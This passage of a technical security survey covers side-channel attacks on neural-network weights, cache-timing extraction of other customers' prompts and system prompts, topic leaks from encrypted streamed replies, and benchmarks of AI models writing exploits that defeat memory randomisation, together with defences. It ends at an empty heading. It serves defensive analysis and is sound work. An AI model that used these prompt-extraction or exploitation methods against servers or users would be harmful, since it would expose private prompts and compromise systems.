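In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked the basic calculation of a neural network, in which the GPU multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. The GPU stores each new total in a register, a small storage location inside the processor. Changing bits takes energy, so the electromagnetic signal tends to be stronger when more of the register's bits change.

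The attacker knows the inputs and the total so far. They guess the next weight, calculate how many bits would change for each input, and check whether these predictions rise and fall with the measured signal. In the table's simplified example, the register starts at zero, so the number of changed bits is the number of ones in the product.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bits changed | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits changed |
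|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 |
| 11 | 33 (binary 100001) | 2 | 55 (binary 110111) | 5 |

If the signal is weak for the first input, strong for the second and weak for the third, the weight is more likely to be 3 than 5.

On a real GPU, other calculations mask most of this signal, so the attacker makes many recordings, called traces, using different inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates the correlation between the predictions and the traces, then picks the value with the highest correlation. The attacker adds that weight's contribution to the running total and uses the same traces to find the next weight.

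Randomising the memory layout does not affect this leak, because the GPU has already copied the weight into a register by the time it multiplies it. The attacker only needs to know when the multiplication happens in the trace, not the weight's memory address.

Diversifying the GPU program could make it harder to find when each weight leaks. Horvath and colleagues learned this timing by first studying an identical GPU running the same software. This preparation would be less useful if the target's program were compiled differently. However, they thought an attacker without a matching device could still find the right calculations through lengthy trial and error.

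### What BarraCUDA recovered

Horvath and colleagues tested two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. Their main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about 5 million parameters, which they set to random values. The parameters are the weights and the biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums of inputs.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
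|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The larger result covers about 0.2% of the network. Horvath and colleagues thought that a full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

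The attack required close physical access. The researchers removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan, and placed a probe beside the power supply's capacitors. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture and the inputs.

Using 8-bit weights made deeper layers harder to attack. One GPU instruction could combine four weights, so an attacker would have to guess all four together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, which worked on a separate test network with a single dense layer, the type that makes up most of a language model. But an attacker directly controls only the first layer's inputs, and Horvath and colleagues did not show that the method works in deeper layers. The attack on 16-bit weights did not need chosen inputs.

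NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

### Architecture and text leak more easily

An attacker can learn a model's architecture with much simpler equipment. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. Each type of layer drew power in a recognisable pattern, which let them reconstruct the structure of networks as deep as ResNet-101. The signal depended on the kind of operation, not its values, so it did not reveal the weights.

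In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up information about a model's architecture through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports a range of up to six metres, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports up to 97.6% accuracy in reconstructing the layers. An attacker with only the architecture would still have to train the model, so Popular Science overstates the technique when it describes it as a way of stealing a company's AI.

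Researchers at North Carolina State University attacked a Google AI chip, and the university's press release describes this as stealing "an artificial intelligence (AI) model". An outside expert quoted in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* says more precisely that they extracted the architecture's hyperparameters, such as the number and size of the layers. These could still help an attacker recover the weights, because BarraCUDA starts from a known architecture.

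Emissions can also reveal what a language model writes. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured emissions from a small computer, the Raspberry Pi 5, while its CPU ran Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. They were 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced. For words outside their training data, the correct token was among their top 100 guesses, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, in 67% of cases. They also recovered the general meaning of prompts. The attack used the model's published weights to interpret the signal, so it threatens users' privacy more than the secrecy of weights.

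### Tensor Cores and a language model

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but modern language models mostly run on Tensor Cores, circuits designed for multiplying matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network with 8-bit weights.

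The Kraken attack needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average. Kraken contrasts this with the millions needed in BarraCUDA, but that comparison fits the older Jetson Nano better. BarraCUDA had already recovered 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano with 300,000 traces on average. Kraken's more important advance is that its attack worked on Tensor Cores, at a higher clock speed.

The Kraken team also tested Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They placed an antenna a metre away, behind glass, and recorded 2 million traces. The test targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target. That left 5,106 candidates per target. The correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This shows that a language model's weights affect the signal even at a distance, but the team did not consider the attack practical.

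### From thousands of weights to billions

The table applies BarraCUDA's analysis time of six minutes per weight to larger models. It assumes that the attacker already has suitable traces, that each weight takes equally long, and that the work divides perfectly between machines. The adapter is a set of extra weights trained by a developer to specialise a public model, so an attacker who has the public model needs to recover only the adapter.

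| Target | Weights | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a language model | 4 million (assumed) | 46 years | 17 days |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 57 years | 3 weeks |
| Small language model | 8 billion | 91,000 years | 91 years |
| Large language model | 405 billion | 4.6 million years | 4,600 years |

More efficient attacks could shorten these times considerably. If an attack needed 100,000 traces instead of 20 million, and the analysis time fell in proportion, 1,000 machines could process the small language model in about five and a half months.

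However, a language model's first layer takes its inputs from the embedding table, so an attacker can choose the tokens but cannot set individual inputs to zero. The Kraken team estimated that finding one weight without this control could mean searching up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities. They thought this practical for an attacker with enough computing power who wanted only an adapter. That seems too optimistic, because BarraCUDA took six minutes to search about 35,000 values. Even with the 200-fold speed-up, one machine would need about 28 years to search 18 trillion for a single weight. The attacker would also have to hold some inputs constant while varying others, which the team acknowledged might not be practical in a language model.

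The attacker would also have to store the recordings. BarraCUDA took 10 billion measurements a second. At one byte per measurement, 20 million recordings of a step lasting 10 milliseconds would fill about 2 petabytes.

Batching, in which the server processes several inputs together, offered little protection on a small GPU. In BarraCUDA, raising the batch size from one input to 16 increased the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. Recording and aligning them took five days instead of two. A busy server would probably be harder to attack, because the attacker would not know other customers' inputs, which would add noise.

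The effect of parallel execution depends on what the parallel units share. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied a programmable chip whose units multiplied the same input by different weights. They could not recover any weight from the whole chip's power consumption once eight units ran together. Even in a simulation without noise, the attack failed at about 15 units. More traces would not have solved this, because some wrong guesses matched the signal better than the right one.

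GPU threads often multiply the same weight by different inputs. Kraken exploits this by predicting the combined signal of a group of 32 threads, so parallelism is not a reliable defence by itself. Attacking a data-centre GPU would still take more equipment, because these GPUs spread the work over many more processing blocks. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need several probes to cover them all. Someone would have to install the probes inside a working server and leave them there for days without disturbing the cooling.

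### Shuffling the calculations

A network's layers have to run in sequence, but the GPU can do the multiplications within a layer in any order. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) suggests choosing a new random order for each run, so that the attacker no longer knows when a particular weight is in use.

Suppose a multiplication that used to happen at a known instant now happens at any of N instants with equal probability. Only one trace in N contains the right signal at the instant the attacker examines, so the correlation falls about N-fold. The random error in a correlation measured from n traces is about 1/√n, so detecting a correlation N times smaller takes about N² times as many traces, or 4,096 times as many for N = 64.

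The attacker can do better by adding up the measurements from all 64 instants. Each sum contains the weight's signal and the noise from all 64 instants. If the noise at each instant is independent and equally strong, the total noise is √64 = 8 times as strong as the noise at one instant, so the correlation falls eightfold and the attacker needs only 64 times as many traces. The following table applies both factors to the recording time. For Kraken, it assumes 100,000 traces recorded at 3 million a day.

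| Attack | No shuffling | Adding up 64 instants | Examining one instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, 16-bit weights | 10 days | 1.8 years | 112 years |
| BarraCUDA, 8-bit weights | 1 day | 64 days | 11 years |
| Kraken | 48 minutes | 2 days | 4.5 months |

Shuffling could make BarraCUDA impractical on the Jetson Nano, but it might barely hinder a patient attacker with a more efficient method. Shuffling the multiplications within a single sum may protect the weights better than these figures imply, because the attacker then doesn't know the running total before each multiplication, which BarraCUDA needs to predict the signal.

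*BlackJack* (2023) tests a hardware version of shuffling. Without the defence, the attack needed 100 traces. With shuffling, weights recovered from 200 traces gave a digit-recognition network 11.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the original. However, 200 traces is a weak test of the defence. By the calculation above, an attack would need 1,600 to 25,600 traces even with only 16 possible positions.

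Shuffling could suit a language model because its sums have many steps. A sum over 4,096 inputs, taken 16 at a time, has 256. A GPU program that ran these steps in a new order for each token would multiply the number of traces an attacker needs by between 256 and 65,536. It might lose little speed, since it could still read weights in large blocks, but none of these studies measured this on a GPU. The order also affects rounding, so the same prompt might occasionally produce a different reply.

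The random order must also stay secret, because an attacker who learned it could put the measurements back in sequence. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) therefore presents a version of a standard shuffling algorithm designed to resist side-channel attacks. Shuffling within a layer does little to hide the architecture, since the layers still run in the same order.

### Masking and noise

Masking splits a value into random parts, called shares, so that no single share reveals it. For example, to multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5, the chip could draw the random number 12 and split the input into 12 and −7. It calculates 3 × 12 = 36 and 3 × (−7) = −21, then adds the results to get 15. The attacker knows the input is 5 but not how the chip split it this time, so they cannot predict the signal from either multiplication.

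Operations other than multiplication and addition are harder to mask, and masking made early designs much slower or made them need much more hardware. In *MaskedNet* (2019), masking raised the running time of a small network from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. *BoMaNet* (2020) describes a fully masked network that took only 3.5% longer but needed 5.9 times the circuit area. According to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), another design had overheads of 64% in area and 5.5 times in energy.

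An operator cannot add circuits to an existing GPU, so masking would have to run in software and would at least double the number of multiplications. If the software split only the inputs, it could read each weight from memory once and use it twice. A server handling few simultaneous requests spends much of its time waiting for weights, so it might have computing power to spare for the extra multiplications, but a busy server could lose about half its capacity. Masking also suits integers better than the floating-point numbers many models use.

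An attacker can still defeat masking by combining measurements of both shares, though this usually takes many more traces. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) therefore adds a light form of shuffling to a masked design. Its tests used up to 2 million traces, a tenth of the most that BarraCUDA needed.

Adding electrical noise is simpler, but it uses extra power, and an attacker can overcome it by recording more traces, as with noise in a cache. Random delays alone are less convincing because attackers can realign their recordings. Horvath and colleagues already had to do this to correct for the GPU's irregular timing.

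For servers in a data centre, physical security is probably a better investment than any of these changes to the calculations. The Kraken paper predicts that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but someone who can open the server can remove the shielding. Shuffling and masking make more sense for devices that customers own, such as cameras and cars, because the manufacturer cannot control who opens them.

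## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches and streamed replies

An attacker needs only a customer account to time replies from a shared prompt cache, and someone who can watch encrypted traffic can time streamed replies without an account. Neither attack needs the probe beside the chip and days of recording that it takes to recover weights from a GPU's emissions. Both reveal information about other people's prompts and a few facts about the model, but not its weights, because a dense model does the same work whatever values its weights have.

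### Why a cached beginning answers sooner

A language model must process the whole prompt before producing its first token. For each prompt token, every attention layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. In ordinary chat models, these depend only on the token itself and the ones before it. If two prompts begin the same way, their keys and values are therefore the same up to the point where the prompts differ, and a server that has kept them from the first prompt can start processing the second from that point.

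Another customer can use the time saved by the cache to test a guess about someone else's prompt. Suppose someone has published what they claim are a company's secret chatbot instructions, and a competitor wants to know whether they are genuine. The competitor sends the text with a different ending, requests a one-token reply and times it. For comparison, they also time random prompts of the same length, which cannot be in the cache.

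*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports timings for such a test on the provider Fireworks, reached through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many model providers. One account sent a prompt of 4,096 tokens, and a second account then sent one that began with the same 3,891 tokens. The second account received its first token after 0.386 seconds on average, compared with 0.428 seconds for random prompts. If the cutoff is set halfway between these, at 0.407 seconds, a faster first token suggests that someone has sent the text recently, and a slower one suggests that nobody has.

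Processing only 205 tokens instead of 4,096 saved the server just 42 milliseconds, presumably because the network and other fixed delays took up most of the time. Internet delays can easily vary by more than that, so a single reply is weak evidence. Fahey compared 250 pairs of replies.

A positive result shows only that someone who shares the cache sent the text before the entry expired, not which customer it was.

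### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try to recover the rest one token at a time, by testing possible next tokens and keeping the one that gets a faster reply. Attackers have used the same shortcut to guess a web server's stored addresses byte by byte. If each of eight positions has four plausible tokens, there are 65,536 possible sequences, but the attacker needs at most 32 tests.

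Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used this method to recover system prompts, the instructions that an application's developer puts before each customer's text. They could tell with 99% accuracy whether a single token was in the cache. The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and needed about 111 requests per token, so a 500-token system prompt would take about 56,000 requests, which an operator could well notice. Song and colleagues assumed a stable connection for their local tests and left better ways of removing internet noise to later research.

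The server also caches the attacker's guesses, so a wrong guess would look right on a second try. Song and colleagues dealt with this by sending batches of unrelated requests to push old entries out of the cache.

Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. An attacker can therefore get a fast reply without using the victim's exact words. The researchers distinguished cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one try and 95.4% after five.

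Cached text is harder to guess when it is stored in larger pieces. vLLM normally stores prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker sees no timing difference until all 16 are right. With four plausible words at every position, a block has about 4.3 billion possible contents. But if the attacker knows 15 of the tokens from a template, only four possibilities remain. Song and colleagues suggest a minimum number of tokens for sharing, but they point out that a match on a longer piece also saves more time, which makes it easier to detect.

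### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues, in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, audited 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a random 5,000-token prompt from a "victim" account up to 25 times, then sent it from an "attacker" account with the last 250 tokens changed. They collected 250 response times for these attacker prompts and 250 for new random prompts, then tested whether the two sets differed, using a significance threshold of one in 100 million.

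Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), customers in different organisations shared a cache. At OpenAI, this sharing was found in a model that turns text into numbers for searching. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, only users in the same organisation shared a cache.

Gu and colleagues used average precision to measure how well an attacker could recognise a cached prompt from timing. The score is 1 when the times separate cache hits from misses perfectly, and it ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the seven providers. More than half of the services tested also included their processing time in the reply, often in undocumented fields, so an attacker did not have to measure it over a noisy network. The largest tests of chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

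The audit's negative results are less reliable. It detected no caching at DeepSeek, which had already announced the feature and which Song and colleagues listed among the services with shared caches. One possible cause of such a result is that a provider can send the two requests to different servers, so the second request misses the cache even if each server shares its cache between customers.

The audit also revealed how one of OpenAI's models worked. In some embedding models, which turn text into numbers, the processing of each token depends on the whole text, including what comes later. Changing the ending would then change the keys and values at the beginning, and the server could not reuse them. OpenAI's server did reuse them for text-embedding-3-small, so Gu and colleagues concluded that it must be a decoder-only model, in which the processing of a token does not depend on later ones.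 OpenAI had not made this public. The finding does not reveal the number or size of the model's layers, so it would help someone copy the model only slightly.

### What providers changed, and what gateways undid

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and waited 60 days before publishing. Several providers made changes in that time, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. *PrefixWall* (Pennas and Guarnieri, 2026) lists the boundaries that large providers now use.

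| Service | Who can share cached prompts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users in one project |
| vLLM | All customers, unless the operator separates them |

These boundaries seem to work for customers who deal with a provider directly. In tests from November and December 2025, Fahey found no cache sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. When he sent requests through OpenRouter, he found sharing at all three, though at OpenAI only 4.8% of requests hit another customer's prompt. OpenRouter normally uses its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their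 own provider keys.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, studied a larger sample of 28 closed models from OpenRouter's rankings for one week in July and August 2026. They found that one account could detect another's cached prompts for 12 of the models. Those 12 accounted for about a third of the sample's traffic. The result was negative for one model and inconclusive for 11, and four were not tested, so the true share could be considerably higher. Sun and colleagues also ran five open-source gateways, and none of them gave each customer a separate provider account by default.

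Gateways cannot easily fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a gateway that uses them to separate its customers must put some in the same workspace once it has more than 100 customers.

Many providers state in each reply how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens are cheaper. Sun and colleagues used these counts instead of measuring response times. On one route, they recovered eight secret words in a row, choosing from four candidates each time. In Fahey's gateway tests, only the Fireworks result depended on timing, and the other two came from these counts. A count can be exact to a single token, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a noisy time measurement. Hiding the time difference would achieve very little if the provider still reported the count.

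### Separate caches and secret salts

The defences differ in how much sharing they give up. The table combines results from different tests, so its rows are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | What another customer can still learn | Speed or money lost | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or secret salt for each customer | Nothing from cache hits | 2.3 to 3.1 times the modelled cost | Sun and colleagues |
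| Sharing only text marked as public | Nothing from private text, if the marking is right | 1.7% to 2.5% higher modelled cost | Sun and colleagues |
| SafeKV | Secrets in about 3% of prompts | Depends on whether its checks have their own GPU | Pennas and Guarnieri |
| PrefixWall | Secrets in about 4% of prompts | Within 5–10% of full sharing | Pennas and Guarnieri |
| Random delay | Everything, given enough requests | The average delay, on every reply | Calculated below |

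A separate cache for each customer removes the signal because no request can reuse an entry that another customer created. Customers still get faster replies when they repeat their own prompts.

A cache salt has the same effect without physically dividing the memory. The server mixes the salt into the hash, or digital fingerprint, that it uses to look up a block, so an attacker who sends the right text with the wrong salt gets a different hash and finds nothing. vLLM introduced salts after its developers acknowledged in 2025 that the time saved by a matching block was large enough to exploit. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* lists this flaw as CVE-2025-46570.

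The salt is a rare example of a random value that protects an inference server very well. It has 128 random bits, too many to guess at once. An attacker cannot guess it piece by piece either, as they can a web server's addresses, because a salt with one wrong bit produces a fingerprint no closer to the correct one than a salt with every bit wrong. The salt can also stay inside the server, whereas ASLR has to hide addresses that the program constantly uses and may disclose.

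The value that separates customers' caches has to be secret, and the server has to choose it. Sun and colleagues found that customers who picked their own values could start sharing a cache again by picking the same one, and that one gateway's chat interface failed to pass the value on. They recommend calculating it from the customer's verified identity and a secret key. When they did this in a gateway connected to OpenAI, sharing between customers stopped in all three trials. But OpenAI describes the field they used as a way to route requests to servers, and does not promise that it keeps customers' caches separate.

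Application developers can get a similar effect by putting a random identifier near the start of each prompt, as NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises. However, the identifier becomes part of the model's input and may reduce its accuracy. In small local tests by Sun and colleagues, two versions of such an identifier lowered the number of correctly completed tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A short trial with a commercial model found no such harm.

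Customers lose more from separate caches when their prompts have more text in common. Sun and colleagues calculated the two- to threefold increase for coding agents and similar tools, which start every prompt with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. Customers who send mostly their own documents would lose much less. In one test by Pennas and Guarnieri, users repeated only their own prompts, and separate caches were about as fast as full sharing.

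### Sharing some entries but not others

For tools with long public instructions, the operator can share the cached instructions between customers and add the salt where each customer's own text begins. This keeps most of the savings from caching, and it exposed no private text when Sun and colleagues simulated 5,713 requests. The operator has to mark the boundary correctly and align it with the cache's blocks, because a block containing both public and private text would leak some of the private text. An operator who knows which instructions are public has little reason to use anything more complicated.

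If the operator doesn't know which text is private, software can try to detect it. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) presents SafeKV, which uses simple rules to catch recognisable items such as email addresses and a small language model to examine what the rules leave undecided. Pennas and Guarnieri report that SafeKV missed indirect hints, such as "I pick up insulin weekly", and addresses spelled out in words.

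PrefixWall, since renamed CacheSolidarity, tracks who uses each cache entry and ignores what the prompts mean. Suppose many users fill in the same template with a patient's name. The first user's prompt creates entries for the template and for that user's patient. When a second user's prompt matches the template, PrefixWall flags the last entry the two prompts share. From then on, other users can reuse the entries for the template but not the ones after it, which contain the first patient's name.

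PrefixWall doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, because nobody has triggered the flag yet. This was possible for 1.5% to 5% of prompts in the four collections tested. PrefixWall also can't protect a secret in the first block. The average failure rate of about 4% understates the problem for a company that wants to hide whether it uses a particular document, because an attacker who already has the document needs only one guess.

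PrefixWall was faster than SafeKV in most of the tests, partly because SafeKV's language model shared a GPU with the model it was protecting. The difference was small on a larger server where SafeKV's language model had its own GPU. Pennas and Guarnieri also built their own version of SafeKV because the original code was not public, so the comparison is tentative.

PrefixWall can save more time by switching its protection off when the server is busy, because queues then delay all replies so much that cache hits and misses look alike. In one test, an intermediate setting of this switch stopped every attack. But the switch relies on noise to hide a timing difference that is still there, which is Pennas and Guarnieri's own criticism of random delay. It would also leave any reported token counts exposed. An operator who wants dependable protection should keep PrefixWall switched on or separate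 customers completely. *Isonomy* (2026) proposes a newer design that aims to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing.

### Why random delay wears down

If Fireworks had added a random delay of between 0 and 400 milliseconds to every reply, the 42-millisecond difference between cache hits and misses in Fahey's test would have been undetectable in a single reply. The delay has a standard deviation of about 115 milliseconds (400/√12). As with noise in a processor cache, averaging n replies reduces this to 115/√n, while the difference between hits and misses remains 42 milliseconds.

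The attacker compares the average with the halfway point, 21 milliseconds from either true value. The table ignores all other sources of variation.

| Replies averaged | Random variation left | Chance of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 ms | 45% |
| 25 | 23 ms | 18% |
| 100 | 12 ms | 3% |
| 400 | 6 ms | 0.01% |

Doubling the range of the delay to 800 milliseconds would force the attacker to send four times as many requests. Every customer would wait an average of 0.4 seconds longer than with no delay, which would roughly double the time to the first token.

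With separate caches, the difference is zero, so the attacker is wrong half the time however many replies they average. Fahey's direct tests of Fireworks are consistent with this. Over 250 pairs, the average time was 0.374 seconds for random prompts and 0.379 seconds for prompts that another account had sent, and the two sets of times did not differ significantly.

Random delay protects a customer's one-time prompt better than the table implies. After the attacker's first test, the server has cached the attacker's own copy, so simply repeating the test gives no new information. A system prompt is a much easier target because the application keeps sending it, so the attacker can wait for the old entry to expire and try again.

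A fixed delay would be safer. The server could hold back any reply that used another customer's cache entry until it had taken as long as an uncached one. The operator would still save computation, and customers would still get faster replies when they repeated their own prompts. But the server would have to predict the uncached time accurately and leave the cached tokens out of its usage reports. If its predictions were consistently off by a few milliseconds, an attacker could detect that difference by averaging too.

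### Topics from encrypted packets

Separating caches does not protect against someone who watches the network. Most chat services stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets, and longer words make bigger packets.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested what such an observer could learn. They trained classifiers to distinguish replies to questions about a chosen topic, money laundering, from replies to unrelated questions. The attack worked on 28 models from major providers, often with an average precision above 98%.

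Average precision can mislead when the topic is rare, so they also simulated an observer looking for one relevant conversation among 10,000 others. For many of the models, the classifier raised no false alarms but found only 5% to 20% of the conversations about the topic. An observer who watched 100,000 conversations, about ten of them on the topic, would therefore identify one or two at best. That is a serious risk where a government wants to find people who ask about a forbidden subject. The observer would not learn what the person wrote, and would have to train a classifier for each topic.

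McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds a varying number of extra bytes to each packet. Batching sends several tokens together, so the observer sees fewer packet sizes and times. Injection adds fake packets between the real ones. All three made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

Random padding is limited by the same arithmetic as random delay. In an illustrative case, a reply of 400 tokens is sent one token to a packet, with 0 to 32 bytes of random padding on each. The padding hides the length of any one token well. But it adds up to about 6,400 bytes, give or take 190, so an observer can subtract 6,400 from the total size and estimate the length of the whole text fairly well. The observer also knows the exact number of tokens, and padding does not change their timing.

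OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure adopted padding anyway, adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft tested the change and judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk on Azure. That is compatible with the paper's more cautious finding, since an attack can do better than chance and still be too inaccurate for searching through thousands of conversations.

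Sending the whole reply at once would hide the individual tokens, but at 20 milliseconds per token, a customer would wait eight seconds to see any of a 400-token reply. A server could instead send packets of equal size every tenth of a second, each containing whatever tokens were ready, plus padding. The observer would then learn little more than how long the reply took, and the text would appear about five tokens at a time.

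## AI systems that write exploits against randomised software

Human researchers developed the memory-layout attacks described so far, which can take an expert weeks. In 2026, AI companies and universities reported that language models had written comparable exploits in hours. This matters for ASLR because its protection has always depended partly on the effort needed to bypass it.

### What Mythos Preview did about random layouts

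*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a language model that Anthropic initially released only to selected partners. The researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and usually gave it no further help.

One of its most complete successes was against a target without a random layout. The model found a 17-year-old overflow in the network file server of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and within hours wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the machine. FreeBSD always loads its kernel at the same address, so the model could look up the code it wanted to reuse. It also needed a value with about four billion possibilities, but it avoided trying them all by finding that some servers disclose most of the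 necessary information to anyone who asks.

Linux randomises its kernel's memory layout. Starting as an ordinary user, the model wrote nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws. Typically, it used one flaw to learn where the kernel was in memory and another to change the data that controls its own permissions. It also found a place where the kernel deliberately gives programs a kernel address, so that leak involved no memory error.

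The model found many Linux kernel flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to Linux's defences as a whole, so the result is only indirect evidence that kernel ASLR works.

They overstate the defences in place when they write that all the exploits they discuss ran on fully hardened systems. FreeBSD had no kernel randomisation to switch on, and the two Linux exploits they explain in detail need a permission that is unavailable on most hardened machines. Their most striking result, 181 working Firefox exploits compared with two for an earlier model, comes from a test without the browser's sandbox or other additional defences, so it gives little information about ASLR.

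The reported costs are low. One of the Linux exploits, which started from a known flaw, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, another operating system, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, though not all were exploitable.

### Switching the defences on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available comparison of the same attacks with and without defences. University researchers designed the benchmark, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and Anthropic helped run the tests of its own models. Each model had two hours to turn a known flaw into an exploit with the defences off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The table shows the number of working exploits with the defences off and on.

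| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Linux kernel | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0% |

The first column is the most informative about ASLR, because stack canaries were the only other defence that changed. Canaries do nothing against most overflows outside the stack, so ASLR probably accounts for much of the drop. The V8 tests also switched on a sandbox, and the kernel tests restricted what an ordinary user could reach, so ASLR's share of those drops is harder to judge.

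Some of the surviving exploits did guess addresses, but they first greatly reduced the number of bits they had to guess. Because ASLR moves memory in whole pages, the last 12 bits of every address stay the same. An attacker who can overwrite only the last 16 bits of a pointer therefore has to guess four random bits (16 possibilities) instead of 28. Other exploits used side channels or changed kernel data whose position they could work out.

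These defences also made exploits more expensive. With the defences off, GPT-5.5's attempts at all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, or about $260 for each of its 120 exploits. If the same spending had produced only the 21 exploits that survived the defences, each would have cost about $1,500. That is almost six times as much, but still affordable for someone who wants a company's model weights.

### Newer models and harder targets

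Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested models on V8 as deployed in real use. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that ExploitBench's scoring repeats the more advanced steps with several random heap layouts, so an exploit that relies on one remembered address fails. Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 21 of the 41 V8 flaws. For one of them, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

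OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen solutions to the benchmark's older flaws, so it also tested the model on 20 recent ones. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI does not say how Astra dealt with randomised memory layouts.

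A V8 exploit is a script that runs inside the program it attacks. Customers of an inference server normally cannot send it scripts to run, so these scores may overstate how easily a model could defeat ASLR on such a server.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, includes a more comparable target. Astra found a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used database server and wrote an exploit that an attacker could use over the network. Irregular does not list the defences in place or explain how the exploit found its addresses. It reports no success against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI describes working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, so the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

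None of these studies reports a test on an inference server or a GPU program. The closest target they tested is FFmpeg, the video software that vLLM uses through OpenCV. Mythos Preview found flaws in several FFmpeg decoders, including those for H.264 and H.265, after several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. An operator who accepts only these two formats would still run some affected code. Carlini and colleagues thought the H.264 flaw they describe would be hard to exploit, and they report no exploit for the others.

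### Randomisation that no longer worked

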